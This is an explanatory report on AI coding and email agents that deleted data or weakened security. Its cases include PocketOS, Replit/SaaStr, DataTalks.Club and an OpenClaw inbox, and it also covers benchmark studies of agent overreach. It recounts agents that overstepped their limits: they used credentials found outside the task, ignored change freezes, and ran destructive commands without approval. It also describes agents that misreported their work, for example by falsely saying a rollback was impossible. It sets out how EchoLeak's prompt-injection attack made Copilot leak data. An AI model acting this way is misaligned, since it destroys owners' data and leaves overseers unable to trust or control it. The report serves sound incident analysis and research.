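# AI agents that delete data or create security weaknesses: the reported incidents, the evidence, and the controls proposed in response

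## What an AI agent is and what counts as an incident

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, and uses the results to choose what to do next. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, run servers, sort email and answer customers. Since mid-2025 they have also reported agents that wiped databases, exposed passwords, or entered computer systems without permission. In some reports, a company lost its records. In others, researchers found a flaw that the vendor fixed before it caused harm, or an employee followed bad advice from a chatbot. Journalists call all of these "incidents", and telling them apart requires some understanding of how an agent works.

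### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can write a command to delete a file but can't run it. Commands are run by the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools (run a command, read a file, search the web), executes the ones the model requests, and adds each result to the model's next input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message to the user instead of requesting a tool.

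Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Tests are short programs that check whether other code works as it should, and auth.ts is a code file that, judging by its name, probably handles logins. On the first pass, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and the harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. On the second, the model asks to read two files, the faulty one and the one that contains the tests. On the third, it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three succeed. On the fourth, it reports that it has fixed the bug and requests no tool, which ends the loop.

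The programmer typed one sentence, and the model worked out which commands to run and which files to open. On a bigger job, it might take dozens of such steps in sequence. Bolin points out that an agent's output therefore includes both its final message and any changes it made on the machine. The message is only a summary of what the agent did, and it can be wrong.

Users can control which requests the harness carries out by approving some tools in advance, blocking others, or having the harness ask each time. When the harness refuses a request, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it is stuck. Trying a different approach is useful if the first command had a typo, but it could also get around a block that someone set for a reason.

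The agent's memory is also limited. The harness adds every instruction, file and result to the context window, the text the model can take in at once. When the window fills, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early in the session.

### Live systems, credentials and other terms

Suppose the tests in Anthropic's example began by emptying a database and filling it with made-up customers, as many tests do. Whether the model's first command was safe would then depend on which database the tests connected to. Software companies usually keep a production system, which real customers use, and a staging system, a copy for trying out changes. The command might look exactly the same in both cases, but emptying the staging database would waste a few minutes, while emptying the production database could destroy the company's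 customer records.

A program gets into either system with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act there. A credential works for whoever presents it, so a key saved on a programmer's laptop will usually work for an agent on that laptop too. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command in a user's terminal that the user could.

A backup is a copy of data from which the owner can restore the original. It helps only if it survives the accident, and it might not if an agent can delete it with the same credential it used to delete the original. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic says these snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

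A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside it. Sandboxes can have gaps by design. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-running tool that Codex supplies, and tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them. It works because the user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, with no reliable barrier between them. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) quotes Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security: "Imagine a person that does everything he reads." The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*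 that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out.

### What counts as an incident

In the strict sense, an agent incident is an event in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm. This definition is narrowed from the one in Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, which collected 253 reported cases. The paper also counted actions that "achieved an attacker's goal against a victim", so its cases include demonstrations on commercial products as well as real losses.

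*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports, classes harm as "realised" only when a real party suffered a real consequence. It classes everything else as "demonstrated", including a working attack on a live product. This is a good test, and Kumar, HN and colleagues deserve credit for its strictness, since their employer sells agent-security products and would presumably benefit from a more alarming count.

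As of July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI incident is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which covers near misses as well as harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates incidents (actual harms) from hazards (potential ones). Its definition of an incident, reproduced on the blog beSpacific, covers any event where an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. It defines a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Wang and colleagues instead use "hazard" for the feature of the environment blamed in a report, such as a test database shared with the live site. Their sense is more useful for working out why something went wrong.

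The word "indirectly" in the OECD's definition brings in cases where people act on an AI's bad advice. In March 2026 Amazon responded to press coverage of outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon had reasons to play down the role of AI. Fortune (2026) recounts that the Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and a later version without that line. But if Amazon's account of this outage is right, a person made the change, and the case falls outside the strict definition. It would also need a different remedy, because taking away the tool's access to live systems would not have stopped the engineer.

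A case at Meta the same month is harder to classify. Jyoti Mann reported in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026) that an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice. Staff without authorisation could then reach sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The OECD's automated monitor lists the case as *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Meta's spokesperson disputed that the agent was the cause, saying, "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," as quoted in Futurism's *Panic Stations*.

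Posting to the forum was itself an action, and nobody had approved it. But the post didn't give anyone access to data; the second employee's change did. Under the strict definition, this is therefore a case of bad advice and an unapproved action. Others could reasonably classify it differently, and Kumar and colleagues mark borderline cases in their registry as debatable.

Deliberate attacks need their own exclusion because they can meet both parts of the definition. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and it succeeds, the agent has acted through a tool and the hospital has been harmed. But the agent did what its operator wanted, so the case counts as a crime rather than an agent incident. Cases are harder to classify when the attacker uses somebody else's agent. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) describes hackers who convinced Meta's support chatbot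 to let them take over other people's accounts. Meta ran the chatbot and did not want this outcome, so if the chatbot itself changed the accounts, the case looks like an agent incident, though one with an attacker behind it. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues analysed, 62 had no attacker.

### Two test cases

Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. The agent ran the commands, so the case meets the first half of the definition. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, which supports the report because a vendor has little reason to falsely admit such a failure.

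Kumar and colleagues code the harm in this case as realised, even though Lemkin later got the data back. That seems right, because a real customer lost live data and had to recover it. Recovery makes the harm smaller, but it doesn't turn the deletion into a near miss.

The other case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could email a Copilot user a message with hidden instructions, and that Copilot, on reading it, would pass confidential data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June.

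This was prompt injection against a real product. Copilot's part in it counts as an action, a label Kumar and colleagues apply whenever a system makes the damaging request with no human choice in between. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the public vulnerability record that GCVE (2025) hosts. The case is therefore a serious demonstration with no documented harm to a customer.

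*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a test of data theft from a real product. It reports that private disclosure of the flaw prevented harm and that there was no evidence of attackers using it. Even so, its subtitle calls the flaw the first "real-world" exploit of its type, and the paper calls it the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" (theft of data) in a production AI system. Willison saw less novelty in EchoLeak, describing it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

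The absence of known EchoLeak victims is decent evidence that there were none, but weaker evidence than it would be for a deletion. The owner of a deleted database usually notices the loss, while an EchoLeak victim might not have noticed the attack because it made Copilot conceal where its instructions came from.

Whether an attack caused harm also doesn't depend on who carried it out. A criminal's attempt harms nobody if it fails, and Kumar and colleagues list a research demonstration as realised harm because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

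### Lost data and weakened security

This report covers two kinds of harm. The first is lost data, where an agent deleted, overwrote or corrupted something its owner wanted to keep. The second is weakened security, where an agent exposed a secret, switched off a protection, gave the wrong people access to private data, or entered a system without permission.

An agent that weakens security usually causes harm even if no one exploits the weakness. If it publishes a password, for example, the owner has to replace the password and check whether anyone used it. Kumar and colleagues apply this reasoning to a research project that found 11,908 working credentials, which they code as realised harm because the affected vendors had to cancel or replace keys. A hole that an agent opens in a company's live system is therefore different from a flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers found in the agent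 itself and the vendor fixed in time.

One event can be both kinds, partly because the same credential often allows an agent to read, change and delete data. An agent that finds an administrator's key and uses it to delete a database has destroyed data and used access that nobody meant it to have. The deleted files may also be part of a system's defences. For example, an agent told to free space on a full server might delete old logs, including any that would have revealed an earlier break-in.

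## Agents that deleted data

A destructive action is one that erases or overwrites data the agent's task did not require it to change. For example, an agent asked to empty a folder of temporary files takes a destructive action if it also empties another folder, but not if it deletes only the files in the folder it was asked to empty.

In the best-documented cases, the main account comes from the person who lost the data, who usually published it within days. Vendors have confirmed some of the deletions, but not always the steps that led to them, so it helps to note who made each claim.

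### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database and, as far as the company could tell, the recent backups too. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

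The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, it hit a credential mismatch, which probably means that the key or password it used was not the one the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

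The agent needed a credential that Railway would accept to delete a volume, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains. Crane writes that the company did not know the token could also delete production volumes, and would never have stored it if it had known.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions. The request contained the token, the command to delete and the volume's ID. Railway's servers carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

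PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion if somebody had deleted the same volume through Railway's website. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that deletions through the API took effect at once and could not be undone. Railway staff already knew this. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and asked whether any copy survived (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The customer's post doesn't mention an AI agent, so a person may well have made the mistake.

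Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project, and says that PocketOS's token was of the broadest kind, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which to pick. Crane and Railway agree that the agent used this token to delete production data.

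Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups in a way that made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and Railway also kept separate copies offsite in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. Crane evidently didn't know about the offsite copies when he wrote his post. PocketOS couldn't use any of these backups that weekend, because it had no way to reach backups it couldn't see.

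On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Reservations and new accounts from the previous three months were gone. Crane restored the old backup, which got the firms working again, but with large gaps in their data. He then spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, the card payment processor. Stripe went on billing some of PocketOS's newest clients, although they no longer had an account in the restored database.

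More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) says Crane announced the data's recovery on Sunday, while *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces the announcement with Monday's date. Time zones might explain the difference. Either way, PocketOS went without its recent data for about two days.

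Leib also quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored "within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper gave ABC News the same figure, counted from when he connected with Crane. But Crane's first post says that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and got the reply "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible." The half hour therefore presumably runs from a later conversation, not from the start of the outage. If so, the restoration itself was quick, and most of the two days was spent trying to reach someone who could carry it out.

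Everyone involved says the data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that Railway recovered "a more recent backup", which could mean that a small amount of data written between that backup and the deletion was lost. None of them gives record counts from before the deletion and after the recovery.

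It is also unclear whether a less visible customer would have had the same result. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Railway politely refused the customer who had deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, and the support thread later closed automatically. Railway may have had no usable copy of that customer's data, but if it had one, publicity may have mattered about as much to PocketOS's recovery as the backup did.

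Crane says that PocketOS had put safety rules in its project configuration. The agent's written explanation, which Crane published, cites a rule against guessing and another against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. The agent broke the rule against guessing if, as its explanation says, it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The wording of the second rule didn't cover the deletion, because Git is a program that tracks versions of code and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. An engineer would still understand that the rule was there to prevent this sort of action.

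Railway's confirmation is strong evidence for the central facts because Railway hosted the volume and received the request. The account of what the agent was doing before it sent that request comes mainly from Crane. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### Replit and SaaStr

The PocketOS agent had to find a key before it could reach live data, whereas the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database nine months earlier had access from the start.

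Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he was making an app for it on Replit, a service for "vibe coding", or creating software by describing it in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code. SaaStr says the deletion came after nine days and more than 100 hours of this work. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both development and live use, so an agent that seemed to be working on a draft was working on the real records. SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined the two would share a database.

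Lemkin had also declared a freeze, which Tom's Hardware quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. According to SaaStr, Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. The agent ran database queries, got empty results, and then, without permission, ran commands that wiped the live data.

The agent reportedly deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware traces these figures to the agent's own report of the deletion, a weak source because the agent also gave Lemkin false information that day. However, SaaStr later stated the same figures itself, and a company should know roughly how many records it had.

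SaaStr also says that Lemkin gave eleven separate warnings in capitals during the freeze. Some of these may have been about fake data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him using the number eleven after describing a video in which he went through several of the agent's errors, including creating a 4,000-record database of fictional people. The agent would still have broken a rule if Lemkin had given only one clear instruction to make no changes. The Register also reports that the agent violated a freeze again on 20 July, after the deletion, within seconds of a post in which Lemkin complained that freezes could not be enforced.

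Replit had a rollback feature that returned a database to an earlier state, but the agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked. The agent's false answer could have done more damage than the deletion, since an owner who believed it would have had no reason to keep looking for a way to recover the data. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the answer.

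Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". His statement supports the two most important parts of Lemkin's account, that the agent deleted the data and that it crossed from development into live data. It doesn't confirm the number of records or warnings.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where the DataTalks.Club course platform already ran. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

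He managed this infrastructure with Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers, networks and databases according to a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything recorded in that file, so a person who runs it needs to be sure which state file Terraform is using.

Grigorev had just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform acted as if nothing existed and began building everything from scratch. In an interview published as Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he expected five or six new items and saw about a hundred. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, so the agent was already creating them when he noticed. He stopped it, but he already had duplicates to clean up.

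Grigorev asked the agent to work out which items were new and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice that Terraform's list now described the real course platform.

The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time and proposed "terraform destroy" as "cleaner and simpler". That would have been good advice earlier, when the list contained only duplicates. Grigorev thought the proposal sounded logical and let the command run. At about 11 p.m. the command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

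Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". The missing state file explains the duplicates, but if it had stayed missing, the destroy command would probably have removed only those duplicates and not the course platform. The agent could delete production through Terraform because the old state file had arrived, when Grigorev believed the cleanup was over.

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. He then found that the automatic snapshots (saved copies of the database) had disappeared along with the database. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and within about 40 minutes AWS staff confirmed that they could see a snapshot that he couldn't. He got the data back about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, he had started planning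 how to rebuild the records for the course then in progress, but he thought the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

Grigorev's two accounts differ on how explicitly he told the agent to leave production alone. In the interview, he says he told it not to touch production, to delete only the new items and to show him a list first. In the earlier post-mortem, he says he wanted the existing infrastructure left alone, but he doesn't mention giving such a direct order. In both accounts, he knew the agent was about to run the destroy command and didn't object. The agent probably broke an explicit rule, but Grigorev consented to the command that broke it, which makes this case quite different from PocketOS. He calls the incident his own fault, and he has little to gain from inventing a story that makes him look careless.

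### An inbox and personal files

The same month, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yue had been trying the agent on a Mac mini, sending it instructions through a messaging app, and it had managed a small test inbox well for weeks.

Yue then connected the agent to a larger, real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. The instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost this instruction during compaction, when the harness summarised the earlier part of the session.

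Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the chat that Yue posted. The agent searched the inbox in batches, then prepared a command to trash every email older than 15 February that was not already on a list to keep. It labelled this command a "nuclear option". Yue asked it what was going on, repeatedly tried and failed to stop it, and finally ran to the Mac mini to shut it down.

TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports "hundreds". The AI Incident Database says only that the agent attempted to delete emails, which may be too cautious, since Yue described watching it delete them. Its entry doesn't mention whether Yue recovered them. The commands in the screenshot were for Gmail, which normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so recovery was probably possible.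 In a reply that Windows Central quotes, Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success on the test inbox.

Yue at least saw the deletions as they happened. In September 2026 an agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 460 a second. At that rate, even an owner sitting at the right computer would lose thousands of files before stopping the agent. Two months later an agent deleted notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who recovered them through Dropbox, an online file-storage service.

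### How the owners got their data back

All three database owners recovered their data from a copy that they couldn't see or had reason to think was gone. Lemkin could run the rollback himself once he tried it. Crane and Grigorev had to wait for a provider to retrieve a copy, which cost one of them about two days and the other about one. Neither had arranged for that copy to be kept. If the providers had kept none, or had declined to look, the two men would have had only what they could piece together from emails and payment records.

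The permanent losses in these cases were therefore small compared with what the agents deleted. Most of the harm the owners describe is downtime and emergency work. At PocketOS, much of this harm affected car rental firms that had never chosen to use an agent.

| Case | What was lost, at least for a time | Did the agent break an explicit rule? | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database, with three months of records missing from the newest backup it could reach | Yes, a rule against guessing; the rule on destructive commands named only git | Backups that Railway still held |
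| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | Yes, a freeze on all changes | Replit's rollback feature, which the agent had said would not work |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Course platform and two and a half years of student work | Probably, though Grigorev let the command run | A snapshot that AWS had kept out of the customer's view |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | More than 200 emails | Yes, an instruction to wait for approval | Unclear; possibly Gmail's trash folder |

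## Why agents delete what they should keep

None of the owners in these cases asked an agent to delete the data they lost. The agents went wrong in different ways, so a fix for one case might not help in another. For example, a stricter instruction would probably not have saved Grigorev's course platform, because he let the command run without realising which list of resources it would use.

### Five causes

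An agent can choose the right action but apply it to the wrong target. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including one clear example of this error. An agent tried to delete a file named "~". On Mac and Linux command lines, a tilde by itself means the user's home folder, where most people keep nearly all their personal files. The agent did not mark the tilde as an ordinary character, so the command deleted the home folder.

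Goal overreach is when an agent goes beyond its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, ".env.old", held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest, but three of the four deleted the passwords. A file with "old" in its name does look like a leftover, but the task didn't require the agents to guess.

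An agent disregards an explicit rule when it does something the user has forbidden, as happened with Lemkin's freeze. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model didn't follow an instruction. In 38 of them the model ignored it, and in 28 the harness had dropped it while summarising a long session (some reports involved both). Yue's inbox is also a case of a dropped instruction. "Disregard" is a slightly unfair word for these cases, because the model no longer had the rule in its context, and a better model alone would not solve the problem. One agent that ignored its rules explained that it gets focused on a problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules". This is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

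In an attempted repair, the agent makes or encounters a small error and does more damage trying to fix it. One agent in the same collection corrupted a settings file while installing an add-on, then deleted the file, and the user lost all the server settings and access tokens in it. Another tried to supply a missing header, a small file needed to build a program, and removed the entire set of tools for building software.

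An agent has unchecked authority when it can take a destructive action without confirmation. A Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The lack of confirmation explains why the deletion wasn't stopped, but not why the agent chose it. Almost any completed deletion involves some unchecked authority, so the label is most useful when people would normally expect a confirmation step and there wasn't one.

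Many cases have more than one cause. One agent was asked to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of a project's code. This was goal overreach, and it also broke an explicit rule, because the user had said "only". The PocketOS incident involved an attempted repair, a wrong target and unchecked authority.

### How an ordinary command reaches too far

When an agent deletes the wrong files, it often does so with a command that looks fine. Suppose an agent empties a project folder called "data" before running a test. The folder is a symbolic link, a pointer that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the project, so the agent deletes customer records that the whole team shares.

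Running "rm -r data" removes only the pointer and leaves the records intact, but "rm -r data/*" follows the pointer and deletes everything in the shared folder. The commands differ by only two characters, and the destructive one is the more natural choice for emptying a folder because it leaves the folder in place. A plain listing of the project would show only the name "data", and the agent would need some reason to ask for a detailed listing, which would show where the pointer leads.

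A shared database, like the one in Lemkin's app, can cause the same problem. A command to clear a table names the table, but the database's address is usually in a separate settings file.

A person asked to approve either command would see the same text as the agent and could easily miss the same thing. Zhong and colleagues found that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files. Agents often don't notice the damage afterwards either. In one report, the agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%.

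### What the file reports add

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. They read 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels. They left out reports where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Their figures on harm also exclude 83 reports that described a weakness with no demonstrated effect, leaving 158 confirmed incidents and 49 demonstrated attacks.

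Deletions made up 39% of these cases, overwriting 44%, and leaked secrets the remaining 17%. Overwriting includes emptying files and replacing working code with placeholders. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files, the user's other files or secrets, so a user who backs up only the project would be unprotected in many of them. All these percentages leave out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

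All three database owners got their data back, but 40% of the reports with a known outcome describe harm that nobody could fully undo. This is probably because many of the deleted files were on personal computers, where no hosting company keeps a spare copy. People may also be more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed quickly, so the share could be lower for deletions in general.

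Their breakdown of causes covers all 290 reports, and a report can have more than one cause. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218, and the way users approved actions to 105. In 50 reports, the model understood the task but widened its scope, which is close to goal overreach. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, a common form of unchecked authority. The harness probably ranks first partly because 83 of the reports describe weaknesses that had not caused damage, and these are often flaws in the harness.

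### Experiments with harmless requests

Reports like these can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because people rarely report cleanups that go well. Researchers can estimate the rate better by giving agents many harmless tasks and comparing the files before and after.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including deleting files without being asked, using about 7,400 test items built from 115 real software projects. It tested three open-source harnesses with three models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In file-management tasks, such as removing one irrelevant file or moving a function to another file, agents made unrequested deletions in 3.5% to 24% of cases, depending on the harness and model. Claude Code did so in 12%. In tasks that only involved writing code, no combination of harness and model made unrequested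 deletions in more than 0.5% of cases.

These agents mostly deleted files they should have kept when the task already involved deleting or moving things. Do and colleagues reviewed the runs and found that agents tended to act before checking which files depended on which, and so removed the wrong one. They report a rate of up to 98.5% for this habit in tasks where agents ran or tested code, but the figure also counts agents that read more files than they needed, which is much less worrying than reading too few.

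Vague requests make mistakes more likely. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, gives "prepare the directory for a clean run" as an example of a request an ordinary user might type. An agent could take it as permission to empty the folder.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such wording matters. The study took 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, and wrote each in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. For each task, the environment and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. The agents ran without human confirmation, in five combinations of harness and model.

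The agents touched the wrong thing or did more than the task needed in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but its detailed results put the share of all runs at 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often didn't act. The lower range better measures how often a prompt led to a violation.

Vague targets did the most harm. When the request identified exactly one object, 67.9% of the runs where the agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. Some of this drop is built into the test, since an agent that guesses between several old branches will often pick the wrong one. But the agents are still at fault for guessing at all. They acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% when the target was clear.

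The size of the possible damage barely affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained, low-impact setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. An experienced engineer would usually slow down before changing a live system.

Agents also exceeded the necessary scope much more often when the task involved shared infrastructure. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the type of work, when changing one separate object, such as a branch of code. The rates rose to 59.8% and 77.2% when the task went through something shared, such as the rules that route traffic to a website. Ji and colleagues describe the highest figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate because they had few tasks of that type. The pattern still fits the linked folder and the shared database, where a change that looks local affects everything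 connected to it.

Telling an agent what it is allowed to do seems to help, though how much is uncertain. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except for a passage setting out what the user permitted. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the passage, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the passage and 15.8% without it. The team had chosen these scenarios by hand, however, and in a larger set that also varied the wording and the files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A clear statement of limits takes little effort and is still worth including, but it probably prevents far fewer errors than the first result implies.

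The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. It counts any out-of-scope change, and also the reading of sensitive files, so these rates are not deletion rates:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

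Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask whether to continue. Agents in OpenHands completed about as many tasks as those in the other harnesses, so inaction doesn't explain their lower rate, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The automatic scoring was also somewhat harsh, since a person who rechecked 50 runs found that about a quarter of those the software had flagged were fine.

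Several of the same researchers ran a follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), with 10,000 runs across four harnesses and five models. OpenHands with GLM-5 had the worst result, 57.2%, and Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex had the best, 4.8%. The follow-up steered each pairing of harness and model towards scenarios where it had already failed and added small nudges to the tasks, so the overall rate of 19.5% is a poor guide to ordinary use. It also flagged any unrequested new file, which may have counted against OpenHands. The harness accounted for 56% of the variation between pairings and the model for 21%, with the rest depending on how the two combined. Both studies support the view that the harness matters a great deal, but their results differ on which one is safest.

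### Whether newer models do better

None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, but their results give little reason to expect a more capable model to delete less. In two of the three open-source harnesses that Do and colleagues tested, GPT-5 made more unrequested deletions than either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-Coder, a smaller open model. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 had the highest rate of fully correct runs and also the highest rate of violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked a question. A model that acts more readily will complete more tasks but also cause more damage, unless its developer also trains it to stop when a request is unclear.

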